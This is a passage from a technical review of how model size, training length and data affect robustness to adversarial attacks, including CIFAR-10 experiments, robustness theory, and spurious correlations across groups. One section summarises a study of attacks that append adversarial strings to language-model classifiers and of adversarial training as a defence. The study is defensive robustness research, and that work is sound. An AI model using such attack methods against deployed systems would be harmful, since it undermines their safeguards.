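Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between training methods, and much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from early stopping. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean against robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain adversarial training, used the model from the best epoch, and got 42.3% against the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

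Choosing the best epoch by its test error is a form of cheating, since it uses the test set to pick the model, but here it made little difference. With 1,000 training images held back to choose the stopping point instead, a ResNet18 had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest test error.

No other standard remedy worked as well when the network was trained to the end. Tuned weight decay left the final robust error above 50%. Blending pairs of training images gave 49.1%, and blanking out a patch of each image gave 48.8%. Stronger penalties prevented overfitting, but only by making the network worse on both training and test images. This is less encouraging than the result for clean error, where tuning weight decay at each width mostly removed the peak.

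The exception was extra data. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, using labels predicted by a standard classifier. Robust error no longer climbed steadily, though it still varied by almost ten percentage points between epochs. It averaged 47.1% at the end of training, no better than early stopping alone, but reached 40.2% at the best epoch.

### Why width helps and longer training hurts

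Longer training and extra width both raise a network's effective model complexity (EMC), so Rice and colleagues tested whether robust overfitting counts against large models. They varied the width of their 28-layer Wide ResNets. The robust error at the end of training rose with width up to a factor of 5 (five times the channels of the basic network), then kept falling as the networks grew wider.

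| Width factor | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

The largest network they could run was the best by both measures. Robust overfitting persisted, with a gap of seven points between the best epoch and the last at width 20. When to stop training mattered more than width, since a width-10 network stopped early beat a width-20 network trained to the end, even though the wider network has about four times as many parameters.

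The turn at width 5 fits poorly with the usual account of double descent. Clean test error normally peaks near the point where training error reaches zero, but at width 5 the networks were still far from fitting their attacked training images.

The EMC hypothesis doesn't explain why width and training time have opposite effects. One could define a robust EMC as the largest number of examples that a procedure can fit with about zero robust error. Widening the network and training it longer both raise this number, yet widening lowered robust test error and longer training raised it. The hypothesis is consistent with these results only because it allows test error to rise or fall near the threshold. A single number for capacity cannot predict robust test error if it leaves out whether the capacity came from width or training time.

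Rice and colleagues conclude that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena, but they don't explain why. The earlier measurements of variance suggest a possible reason. A wider network has more ways to fit the same data, and separately trained networks agree more closely at large widths. Longer training doesn't change which functions the network can represent, but it pushes the network to fit whatever it hasn't yet fitted, which raises test error if most of what remains is misleading.

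### Attacked images as mislabelled images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training creates a mismatch between images and their labels, which acts as label noise even if every original label is correct. An attack that makes a picture of a horse harder to recognise may also make it look a little more like a deer, and so change the correct label, or at least how certain that label should be. Adversarial training still gives the altered picture its old label with full confidence.

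A small shift in class probabilities is enough to produce a peak in test error. If attacks move 10% of the probability from the original class to others, about 10% of the training labels are in effect wrong, because the shift applies to every image. In ordinary training, deliberately mislabeling 10% of the images produces a clear peak.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the noise. The bound grows with the adversary's limit and with how ambiguous the original images are. The proof assumes that the probability of an image's own class curves upwards in every direction around that image. This assumption can't hold at an image where the probability is at its highest, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

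In the most informative experiment, the researchers separated the effect of the altered images from that of adversarial training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a network that was already robust, and then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. Test error still rose and later fell again when the limit on the size of the changes was large. It did not rise this way when they trained on the original images or on images with random noise added, even when the noise was several times larger than the adversarial changes. Altering the images therefore causes overfitting only if the alterations mislead a classifier.

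They also confirmed two predictions of the account, that robust overfitting would fade when the adversary's limit was small and when they trained only on images that a group of other networks classified confidently.

If adversarial training contains label noise, a long enough run should also show epoch-wise double descent. Dong and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with a fixed learning rate for far longer than usual. With a width factor of 5, robust test error fell, rose, and started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it fell throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen the same three patterns in ordinary training with noisy labels.

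This weakens Rice and colleagues' conclusion that the two phenomena are separate, since their 200-epoch runs would have ended long before any recovery. Their advice to stop early still holds, because waiting for the recovery takes much more compute. The recovery took at least five times as long as their full run, and each step already took several times the usual compute.

If this account is right, correcting the labels should help. Dong and colleagues first adversarially trained one network. They then trained a second, replacing each hard label with a mixture of that label and the first network's predicted probabilities for the altered image. They used a validation set to determine the mixture. The table gives robust test error for ResNet-18s against AutoAttack.

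| Data | Labels | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 52.65% | 58.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrected | 50.95% | 51.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 75.21% | 80.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrected | 73.64% | 73.76% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Original | 82.80% | 84.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Corrected | 81.71% | 81.61% |

The errors are higher than those of Rice and colleagues' ResNet18, probably because AutoAttack is stronger. With corrected labels, robust overfitting almost disappeared, and results at the best epoch improved by one to two points. Correcting the labels requires a second full run of adversarial training. The improvement is weak evidence for the explanation, because softer labels regularise training whether or not the original labels were wrong. The experiment with fixed altered images supports the explanation more directly.

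### The shape of the activation function

Robust overfitting also depends on the activation function. The common choice, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$, bends gradually. Singla, Singla and colleagues (*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2021) adversarially trained ResNet-18s with five activation functions and found that those with the lowest maximum curvature overfitted least.

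| Data | Activation | Robust training error, end | Robust test error, end | Robust test error, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 17.5% | 50.8% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 43.9% | 51.1% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 20.1% | 81.2% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 62.2% | 75.7% | 74.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error shrank from 33 points to 7, almost entirely because the model fit the training data worse. Robust test error was no better at the end of training and slightly worse at the best epoch. On CIFAR-100, SiLU did much better than ReLU at the end of training, but ReLU with early stopping did just as well.

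LeakyReLU also has a corner, and reducing the change of slope there reduced overfitting in the same way, so smoothness is not what matters. Low curvature isn't always desirable either. Singla and colleagues varied one parameter of an activation function that includes SiLU as a special case, making it more and more sharply curved. The gap between robust training and test accuracy grew from 2 points to 39, but robust test error fell from 54.8% to 49.4%. The function with the smallest gap therefore produced the least robust network.

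Singla and colleagues repeated the width experiment with both ReLU and SiLU networks. As width grew, ReLU networks showed double descent in robust error, while SiLU networks improved steadily. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, but at the largest widths the two performed equally well. Like regularisation in the linear models, low curvature removes the peak and helps networks of moderate size, but it adds little once the network is very wide.

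### Scaling laws for robust image classifiers

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from model size, data or computation. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted one to 320 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, mostly to find out how far additional computing power could raise robust accuracy. The best published robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 had risen from 44% in 2017 to 71% in 2023, and the leading networks were very large.

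Under their law, the best robust accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}\approx1.023$, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. They conclude that scaling computation is an ineffective and inefficient way to improve robustness.

That conclusion is too pessimistic about network size because their training sets hardly grew. They had at most the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a million synthetic ones from an image generator, so extra computation went into larger networks, longer training and stronger attacks on much the same images. In their own results, network size mattered more once they added the synthetic images.

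Bartoldson and colleagues varied data and size together. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of differing quality. In nearly all of these runs the network met each image only once. Their main law for the loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, while $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

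This formula can't produce a peak, since every term falls or stays constant as $N$ grows. It fitted their results well, as one would expect when a network is constantly trained on new images and has little opportunity to memorise any of them. This fit does not show that the peak in robust error disappears when a network trains repeatedly on the same 50,000 images.

The law implies that, with good synthetic images, the best number of parameters and the best number of images both grow roughly as the square root of the available computation. With poor images, most of any extra computation should go into a larger network, since the network learns little from more of them.

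By this estimate, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and got 71.59%. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is often worthwhile because a smaller network takes less computation to run.

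The best network, trained on 500 million real and synthetic samples, set a record in 2024 with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The fitted laws predicted that with further scaling, robust accuracy would rise slowly and then plateau near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images.

To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which attacks had fooled this network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other test images right. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of these, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

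The predicted plateau is strikingly close to human accuracy, but the match deserves little weight. The plateau is extrapolated from networks that all scored below 75%, and the human sample was only three researchers from the same team. The invalid images also came from attacks on one network, and attacks on a stronger one might make more images unrecognisable.

The human results give Dong and colleagues' account some independent support. If an attack within the usual limit can turn a picture into a convincing example of another class, then adversarial training must sometimes train the network on wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce such images.

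Even reaching 90% is impractical. They estimate that matching human performance with these methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. For CIFAR-10, extra capacity therefore helps when the data grow with it, but most of the remaining improvement would have to come from better training methods.

### Language models

An attack on a language model changes its text input, so there is no natural equivalent of a limit on colour values. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether larger models resist attacks better. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, one found a weak benefit from size but compared only three sizes, while another found that attacks using very long prompts often worked better on larger models.

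Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, made the comparison over a much wider range. They built classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and from the more capable Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and checking whether two passwords match. They measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after an attack added a short string to the text. Counting only initially correct answers keeps a weak model's ordinary mistakes from looking like a lack of robustness.

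Size alone did not reliably make models more robust to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and when the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Size mattered less in the Qwen2.5 models and gave them no benefit on spam.

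These results provide little evidence about whether robust error peaks. Howe and colleagues adapted each model to its task with 20,000 labelled examples. With two classes, Belkin and colleagues' counting rule puts the threshold near 40,000 parameters, and even the smallest model has about 190 times that many. All the models are therefore far past the threshold, where extra capacity is supposed to help, but it improved robustness inconsistently.

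Adversarial training made a much larger difference than size. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of examples from the pool and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and with enough rounds it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total computation, because each round required more. A large model that started with an advantage kept that advantage, but the advantage did not grow.

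Among models that had already been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that this is because large models learn more from each example in safety training. That would fit their results on adversarial training, but the models' developers did the safety training, so outsiders can't check whether all sizes received the same amount.

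Larger models were also more robust to a slightly unfamiliar attack. Howe and colleagues trained the models against attacks that put the adversarial string at the end of the text, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones lost much of it. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

They also measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a given model as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the attacker's requirement, so an attacker who also doubles their computation gains an advantage. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, defending a sufficiently large model would take less computation than attacking it, but the largest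 model they tested had not reached that point, and the defender did worse against attacks it had not trained for.

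## Proofs about capacity and adversarial robustness

In the experiments, wider image networks mostly resisted attacks better, larger language models did so only on some tasks, and longer training often reduced robustness. The theoretical results also seem mixed. One theorem shows that a model can fit noisy data smoothly only if it is very large, while a separate calculation shows that the robust error of an adversarially trained model can rise as the model grows. Both can be true because they concern different quantities.

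### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for every pair of inputs } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function $f$ is its steepest slope anywhere. Suppose a classifier picks one class when $f$ is positive and the other when it is negative. If $f(x)=1$, an adversary must move $x$ by at least $1/L$ to change the answer. So when $L$ is small, small changes to an input can't change the answer if the classifier gets that input right by a clear margin.

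Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on $L$. Take $n$ training examples with $d$-dimensional inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and 1, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of $\sigma^2-\Delta$. This is below the noise level, so the model must have fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

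$$L\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

With about $n$ parameters, which is normally enough to interpolate, $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping $L$ constant takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many.

The proof uses a property of the data distribution called isoperimetry. In high dimensions, this property means that a function that changes slowly has almost the same value at almost every input. The chance that $f(x)$ differs from its average by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, where $c$ depends on the distribution. With $c=1$, $d=3{,}072$ and $L=10$, the chance of a difference of 1 or more is below one in two million.

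Suppose the labels are random, half of them 1 and half −1. To fit them, $f$ must differ from its average by at least 1 on every example with one of the two labels. Ignoring constants, the chance that one fixed function does this is at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size can produce only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the bound.

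The limit on parameter size matters because a single parameter of unlimited size could index a list of all smooth functions. The noise matters too, because without it the true function might be smooth and small models might represent it exactly. Pruning doesn't avoid the bound, because only non-zero parameters count. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, gains only a logarithmic factor. Early stopping avoids the bound, because a network that stops training before it fits the noise doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Bubeck and Sellke connect this to the success of early stopping in adversarial training.

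About $nd$ parameters are also enough for some smooth function to fit the data. One such function is a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training input, each scaled by that input's label and falling to zero at distance 1. Its parameters are the inputs and labels, which total $n(d+1)$ numbers. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so no bump reaches another training input and the function fits every label. But a new input is also almost always more than 1 from every training input, so the function is zero there and useless for prediction. A smooth fit requires a large model, but neither size nor smoothness guarantees robust accuracy.

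A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that robust accuracy is low, either. The function may be steepest far from any real image, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can interpolate noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Researchers measured sensitivity inside trained networks and found that it peaked at the interpolation threshold, but they averaged it over images, so their measurements don't test the law.

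### What the bound gives for real data

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. But neighbouring pixels are alike, so images vary independently in fewer than 3,072 directions. The number of these directions is called the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the figure for CIFAR-10 were also 40, $nd$ would be 2 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for both cases, leaving out the theorem's constants.

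| Parameters | $d=3{,}072$ | $d=40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 6.3 |
| 1,558,026 (the five-layer network) | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 15 million | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| 150 million | 1.0 | 0.12 |

According to the first column, most of the networks in the width sweeps are too small to fit noisy labels smoothly, but according to the second, an ordinary five-layer network is large enough.

The same uncertainty affects the data sets that Bubeck and Sellke discuss. On MNIST, Madry and colleagues found that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% near 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. That is closer than the 60,000 that one parameter per example would give.

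For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of colour values and estimate that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small. However, they also cite an estimate of 40 for the effective dimension, and with that figure 14 million images would need only 560 million parameters, a size already tried. They have reason to prefer a higher figure, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. A sphere of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions counts as having $d/r^2$ dimensions. They call the whole comparison highly speculative, and an engineer could not use it to choose a network size.

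### Extensions of the law

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops that assumption and proves that for any data inside a ball of radius 1, $L$ is at least of order $\Delta\sqrt{n/p}$. The factor $d$ disappears because, for arbitrary data, smooth functions need not become more nearly constant as the dimension grows. Wu and colleagues take the bound to mean that about $n$ parameters may be enough, and note that a model with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. The theorem leaves open the possibility that small models suffice on images but doesn't prove it, because a bound that covers every distribution must hold even for the easiest one.

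Their second theorem holds for models of any size. It shows that $L$ is at least of order $\Delta n^{1/d}$, because more points in a bounded space lie closer together and noisy labels make close neighbours disagree. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and even with 10 effective dimensions it is only about 3. The theorem also multiplies this factor by a constant smaller than 1/700, so the bound matters only when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. Wu and colleagues suggest that it might help to shrink very large training sets or add dimensions to the inputs. Neither is good advice for image classifiers on this evidence, since large amounts of good synthetic data improved robust accuracy in the scaling experiments on CIFAR-10.

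Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026) take a first step in *Does Order Matter*. If an adversary can move inputs by up to $\varepsilon$, a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ and clean training error $\hat R$ has a robust training error of at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$, while its robust test error can't be below the noise variance $\sigma^2$. For example, if $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, robust training error is at most 0.09, so robust test error is at least 0.16 higher. A smooth model that has fitted noise must therefore have a much lower robust error on its training data than on test data.

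More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on $L$. The bound over all smooth functions is still of order $n^{1/d}$, while the bound for functions with small robust loss also depends on the size of the attack. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so we can't use either to determine whether a larger network would have a lower robust error. The second bound is informative only if $n^{-1/d}$ is small compared with $\Delta$, and $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 for CIFAR-10.

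### The curse of overparametrization

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated robust test error directly for the two-layer network that Mei and Montanari had used for clean error, which has $p$ fixed random first-layer units. Each input has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and its label is a linear function of the input, with signal strength 1, plus noise. Adversarial training sets only the output weights $\theta$ of the network $f_\theta$, using squared error as the loss and no other regularisation. The adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance up to $\varepsilon$.

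Hassani and Javanmard let $p$, $n$ and $d$ go to infinity in fixed proportions. In this limit, an attack of fixed length switches very few ReLU units on or off, so the network is nearly linear over the inputs the adversary can reach. The worst attack raises the error from $|y-f_\theta(x)|$ to about $|y-f_\theta(x)|+\varepsilon\|J\theta\|$, where the matrix $J$ depends only on the first-layer weights. Adversarial training therefore works like ordinary training with a penalty on large output weights. They then replace the features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance and solve the resulting problem exactly. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples matched the predicted curves.

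The shape of the curve depends on the strength of the attack:

- With no attack, the error peaks at $p=n$ and is lowest for an infinitely wide network, as Mei and Montanari had found.
- With noiseless labels and an attack of length 0.5 or less, robust error is lowest at a finite width past the threshold, and then rises. With a noise variance of 0.5, the same happens for attacks up to 0.05.
- With an attack of length 1 or more, robust error rises from the start, peaks past the threshold and falls again, but never gets below the error of always predicting zero.

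The peak moves further past $p=n$ as the attack gets stronger, which fits the expectation that attacked data take more capacity to fit.

The results for strong attacks are less relevant than the rise in robust error under weak attacks. An attack of length 1 can change the value of the true linear function by 1, which is as large as the function's typical variation, yet the target label stays the same. This is closer to repainting a horse as a deer than to adding faint static to the picture. Even a model that matched the true function exactly would have a robust error of 2.63 at a noise variance of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero.

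The set-up may explain why robust error rises with width. A model needs only a modest multiple of $d$ random units to fit a linear function of $d$ inputs, and further units mainly help it fit noise. A wider network can't learn better features, and the true function has no more detail to capture. With 100 or 1,000 examples per input dimension and an attack of length 0.1, Hassani and Javanmard found that robust error rose over the whole range of widths.

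### Attacks on linear regression

In linear regression, the effect of an attack has a simple exact form. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that an adversary who may move the input by a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ changes the squared error to $(|y-x^\top\hat\beta|+\varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|)^2$. The average of this is between one and two times

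$$\text{test error}+\varepsilon^2\|\hat\beta\|^2 .$$

So robust error has a double-descent curve whenever the test error and the length of the coefficient vector both do. The table illustrates this with the first example from the section on linear models, which has 100 data points, noise variance 1 and signal 5, under an attack of length 1.

| Features | Test error | Average $\Vert\hat\beta\Vert^2$ | Lower bound on robust error |
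|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.02 | 6.02 | 8.04 |
| 90 | 11.00 | 15.00 | 26.00 |
| 110 | 12.57 | 15.66 | 28.22 |
| 200 | 4.51 | 3.51 | 8.02 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 0.61 | 6.22 |

Between 200 and 1,000 features, the test error rises but the bound on robust error falls. The larger model gains robustness by shrinking its coefficients, and therefore its predictions, towards zero. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 6 under any attack, which is better than every model in the table.

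The comparison also favours large models because inputs with more features are longer, so an attack of length 1 is relatively weaker against them. If the inputs are rescaled to keep their length constant as features are added, the coefficient term approaches a constant instead of falling to zero. This constant grows with the number of training examples, so more data can increase robust error.

An adversary who may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ does more damage. The attack adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients to the absolute prediction error, and in Ribeiro and Schön's simulations this sum stays near $0.8\sqrt n\,\|\beta\|$ regardless of the number of features. When the inputs are rescaled to constant length, the sum grows, and robust error increases in proportion to the number of features. This happened even when each feature was a noisy measurement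 of 20 hidden variables, although clean test error and robust error under Euclidean attacks both kept falling past the threshold in that case. Rescaling so that the largest feature stays constant almost eliminated the growth. That is closer to how images behave, since adding pixels does not make each one fainter.

Regularisation can also prevent the growth if it matches the attack. Adversarial training with feature-by-feature attacks prevented it, and so did lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute coefficients. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, did not prevent it at any strength tested.

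### Can more data hurt a robust model?

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied how the number of training examples, rather than the size of the model, affects the error of adversarially trained classifiers on clean data. Their main theorem concerns two classes of normally distributed points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a classifier with a bounded weight $w$ per feature and loss $-ywx$. More data lowers the clean error if the attack strength $\varepsilon$ is small, raises it if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\mu$, and produces double descent if $\varepsilon$ is slightly less than $\mu$.

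The double descent in this theorem appears to come from a mistake in the algebra. With one feature, adversarial training maximises $wu-\varepsilon|w|$ for $|w|\le W$, where $u$ is the average of $y_ix_i$. Min and colleagues use the solution $w=W\,\mathrm{sign}(u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u))$, which reverses the classifier whenever $|u|<\varepsilon$. If $u=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$, this gives $w=-W$ and a value of $-1.4W$, but $w=0$ gives 0. If $w$ is set to 0 whenever $|u|<\varepsilon$, the clean loss falls steadily with more data for every attack weaker than $\mu$, and the middle regime disappears. The strong regime remains in a milder form. With enough data, $u$ settles near $\mu$, which is below $\varepsilon$ in this regime, so the learner sets its weight to zero.

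Their simulations with other losses don't rely on this formula. When they measured error by counting wrong answers, with $\mu=\sigma=1$, the error rose and then fell for attack strengths between 0.7 and 1.0. For a support vector machine with two features, more data started to hurt at an attack strength between 0.5 and 0.7, although the signal in each feature was 1.

A second theorem gives the clearest example of how more training data can hurt. The points lie in pairs, with a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point directly below it at height $-\mu$, and the boundary can have a different height for each pair. To protect a positive point against an attack of size $\varepsilon$, the boundary must drop below $\mu-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon>2\mu$, this puts the boundary below the negative point, so the classifier gets that point wrong. Each extra training example makes another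 such mistake more likely. If $\varepsilon<2\mu$, the clean error is zero however few examples there are.

In both theorems, more training data does harm when the adversary can alter an input enough to move it into the other class. Attacks of this kind also occurred in the image experiments, where some altered pictures no longer showed their original class. The theorems assume normally distributed classes or evenly spaced pairs of points, so they don't estimate how common the problem is with real data.

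### Where the two lines differ

The law of robustness is a lower limit on steepness for every model that fits noise. The curse is the robust test error of one particular training procedure. They can be compared on the same scale. Hassani and Javanmard's inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, so on inputs of length 1 their attack has length $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. A model at the law's limit would change its output by at most about

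$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac np},$$

or half of $\varepsilon$ with four times as many parameters as examples. The limit keeps falling as $p$ grows, but nothing forces the trained model to stay close to it, and robust error can rise while the limit falls.

They also disagree about whether fitting the training data is desirable. The law applies only to models that fit noise. Hassani and Javanmard argue that a robust model may do better if it doesn't fit the noise, because it has to balance the error at each training point against the error in the region around it. A small model that fits its data imperfectly can have a small Lipschitz constant without violating the law.

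The law predicts that a network that memorises noisy labels will have places where its output changes sharply with small changes in the input, unless the network is very large, and that stopping training early avoids this. Both predictions fit the experiments of Rice and colleagues, in which wider networks had lower robust error and early stopping helped more than doubling the width did. The law doesn't apply to networks trained on each synthetic image only once, since they have little chance to fit noise.

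The curse of overparametrization predicts that robust error peaks at a larger width than clean error, which fits the prominent peak that Nakkiran and colleagues found under adversarial training. It also predicts that robust error can rise again in very wide networks, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hassani and Javanmard cite experiments in which wider networks were often less stable under attack, but the widest network in Rice and colleagues' sweep was the most robust. The second rise is the prediction least likely to carry over to deep networks trained on photographs, because these networks learn their features and a photograph's label is far from a linear function of its pixels. It is most plausible when the data set is small and noisy and a modest network can already represent the useful features.

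## Capacity and error on shifted data and minority groups

A model can also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with, because they come from a different source than the training data or belong to a group that was rare in it. Larger models often do better when the source changes. Extra capacity can help or seriously harm performance on rare groups, depending on the training method.

### Spurious cues and reweighted training

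A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without any causal link to it, so it fails on some examples. A standard test is Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird, but 56 waterbirds appear on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Each combination of label and cue is a group, so both data sets have four groups.

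Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet10. For Waterbirds, they kept a trained ResNet18 fixed and fitted a linear classifier to a varying number of random projections of its features. They gave rare groups more weight in the loss, the usual remedy for imbalance.

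As the models grew past the interpolation threshold, average test error fell and worst-group error rose. On CelebA, worst-group error went from 25.6% to over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best over-parameterised one had 42.4%.

### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large model can reach zero training error by learning the spurious cue and memorising the exceptions. Training favours this solution when it leaves fewer examples to memorise than other solutions do.

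A small calculation shows the effect with 1,000 pictures, 990 of which have the background that matches the bird. The bird's shape indicates the wrong class in 5% of pictures. The label and both cues are coded as +1 or −1. A small linear model has one weight $a$ for the background and one weight $b$ for the shape. A large model also has many random features. These give each picture its own direction, here of squared length 4, in which the model can correct its output for that picture alone.

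If the cues leave an error $r_i$ on picture $i$, correcting it adds $r_i^2/4$ to the squared norm of the weights. The minimum-norm fit therefore minimises

$$a^2+b^2+\tfrac14\sum_i r_i^2,$$

which is ridge regression on the two cues. Group weights drop out, because they multiply training errors that are all zero. The table gives approximate results for new pictures.

| Model | Weight on background | Weight on shape | Average error | Error when background misleads |
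|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, groups weighted equally | 0 | 0.90 | 5% | 5% |
| Large, groups weighted equally | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1% | 100% |
| Large, trained on 10 pictures of each kind | 0 | 0.75 | 5% | 5% |

The large model has a lower average error than the small one but gets every exceptional picture wrong. This result depends on how reliable the two cues are. If the shape misled in only 0.5% of pictures, the large model would put a weight of 0.35 on the background and 0.65 on the shape, and would classify nearly all the exceptions correctly. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that the relative sizes of the groups matter, as does how noisy the spurious cue is compared with the real one. They also prove that, in a linear setting, a preference for memorising fewer examples can make over-parameterisation harmful.

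Sagawa and colleagues recommend discarding most of the majority-group data, as in the last row of the table. Cutting all four CelebA groups to the size of the smallest leaves 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the reweighted models at their best size. Strong regularisation is another option, since it stops a large model from fitting every example, so the group weights can still affect what it learns.

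### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Reweighting and subsampling need group labels, which engineers often don't have. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore studied ordinary training, in which every example counts equally. They varied the depth and width of BERT, a Transformer language model, and of three families of image network. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights learned on a larger general data set (pretraining).

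Worst-group error never rose appreciably with network size. Size made little difference in networks trained from scratch. In pretrained networks, worst-group error fell with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18.

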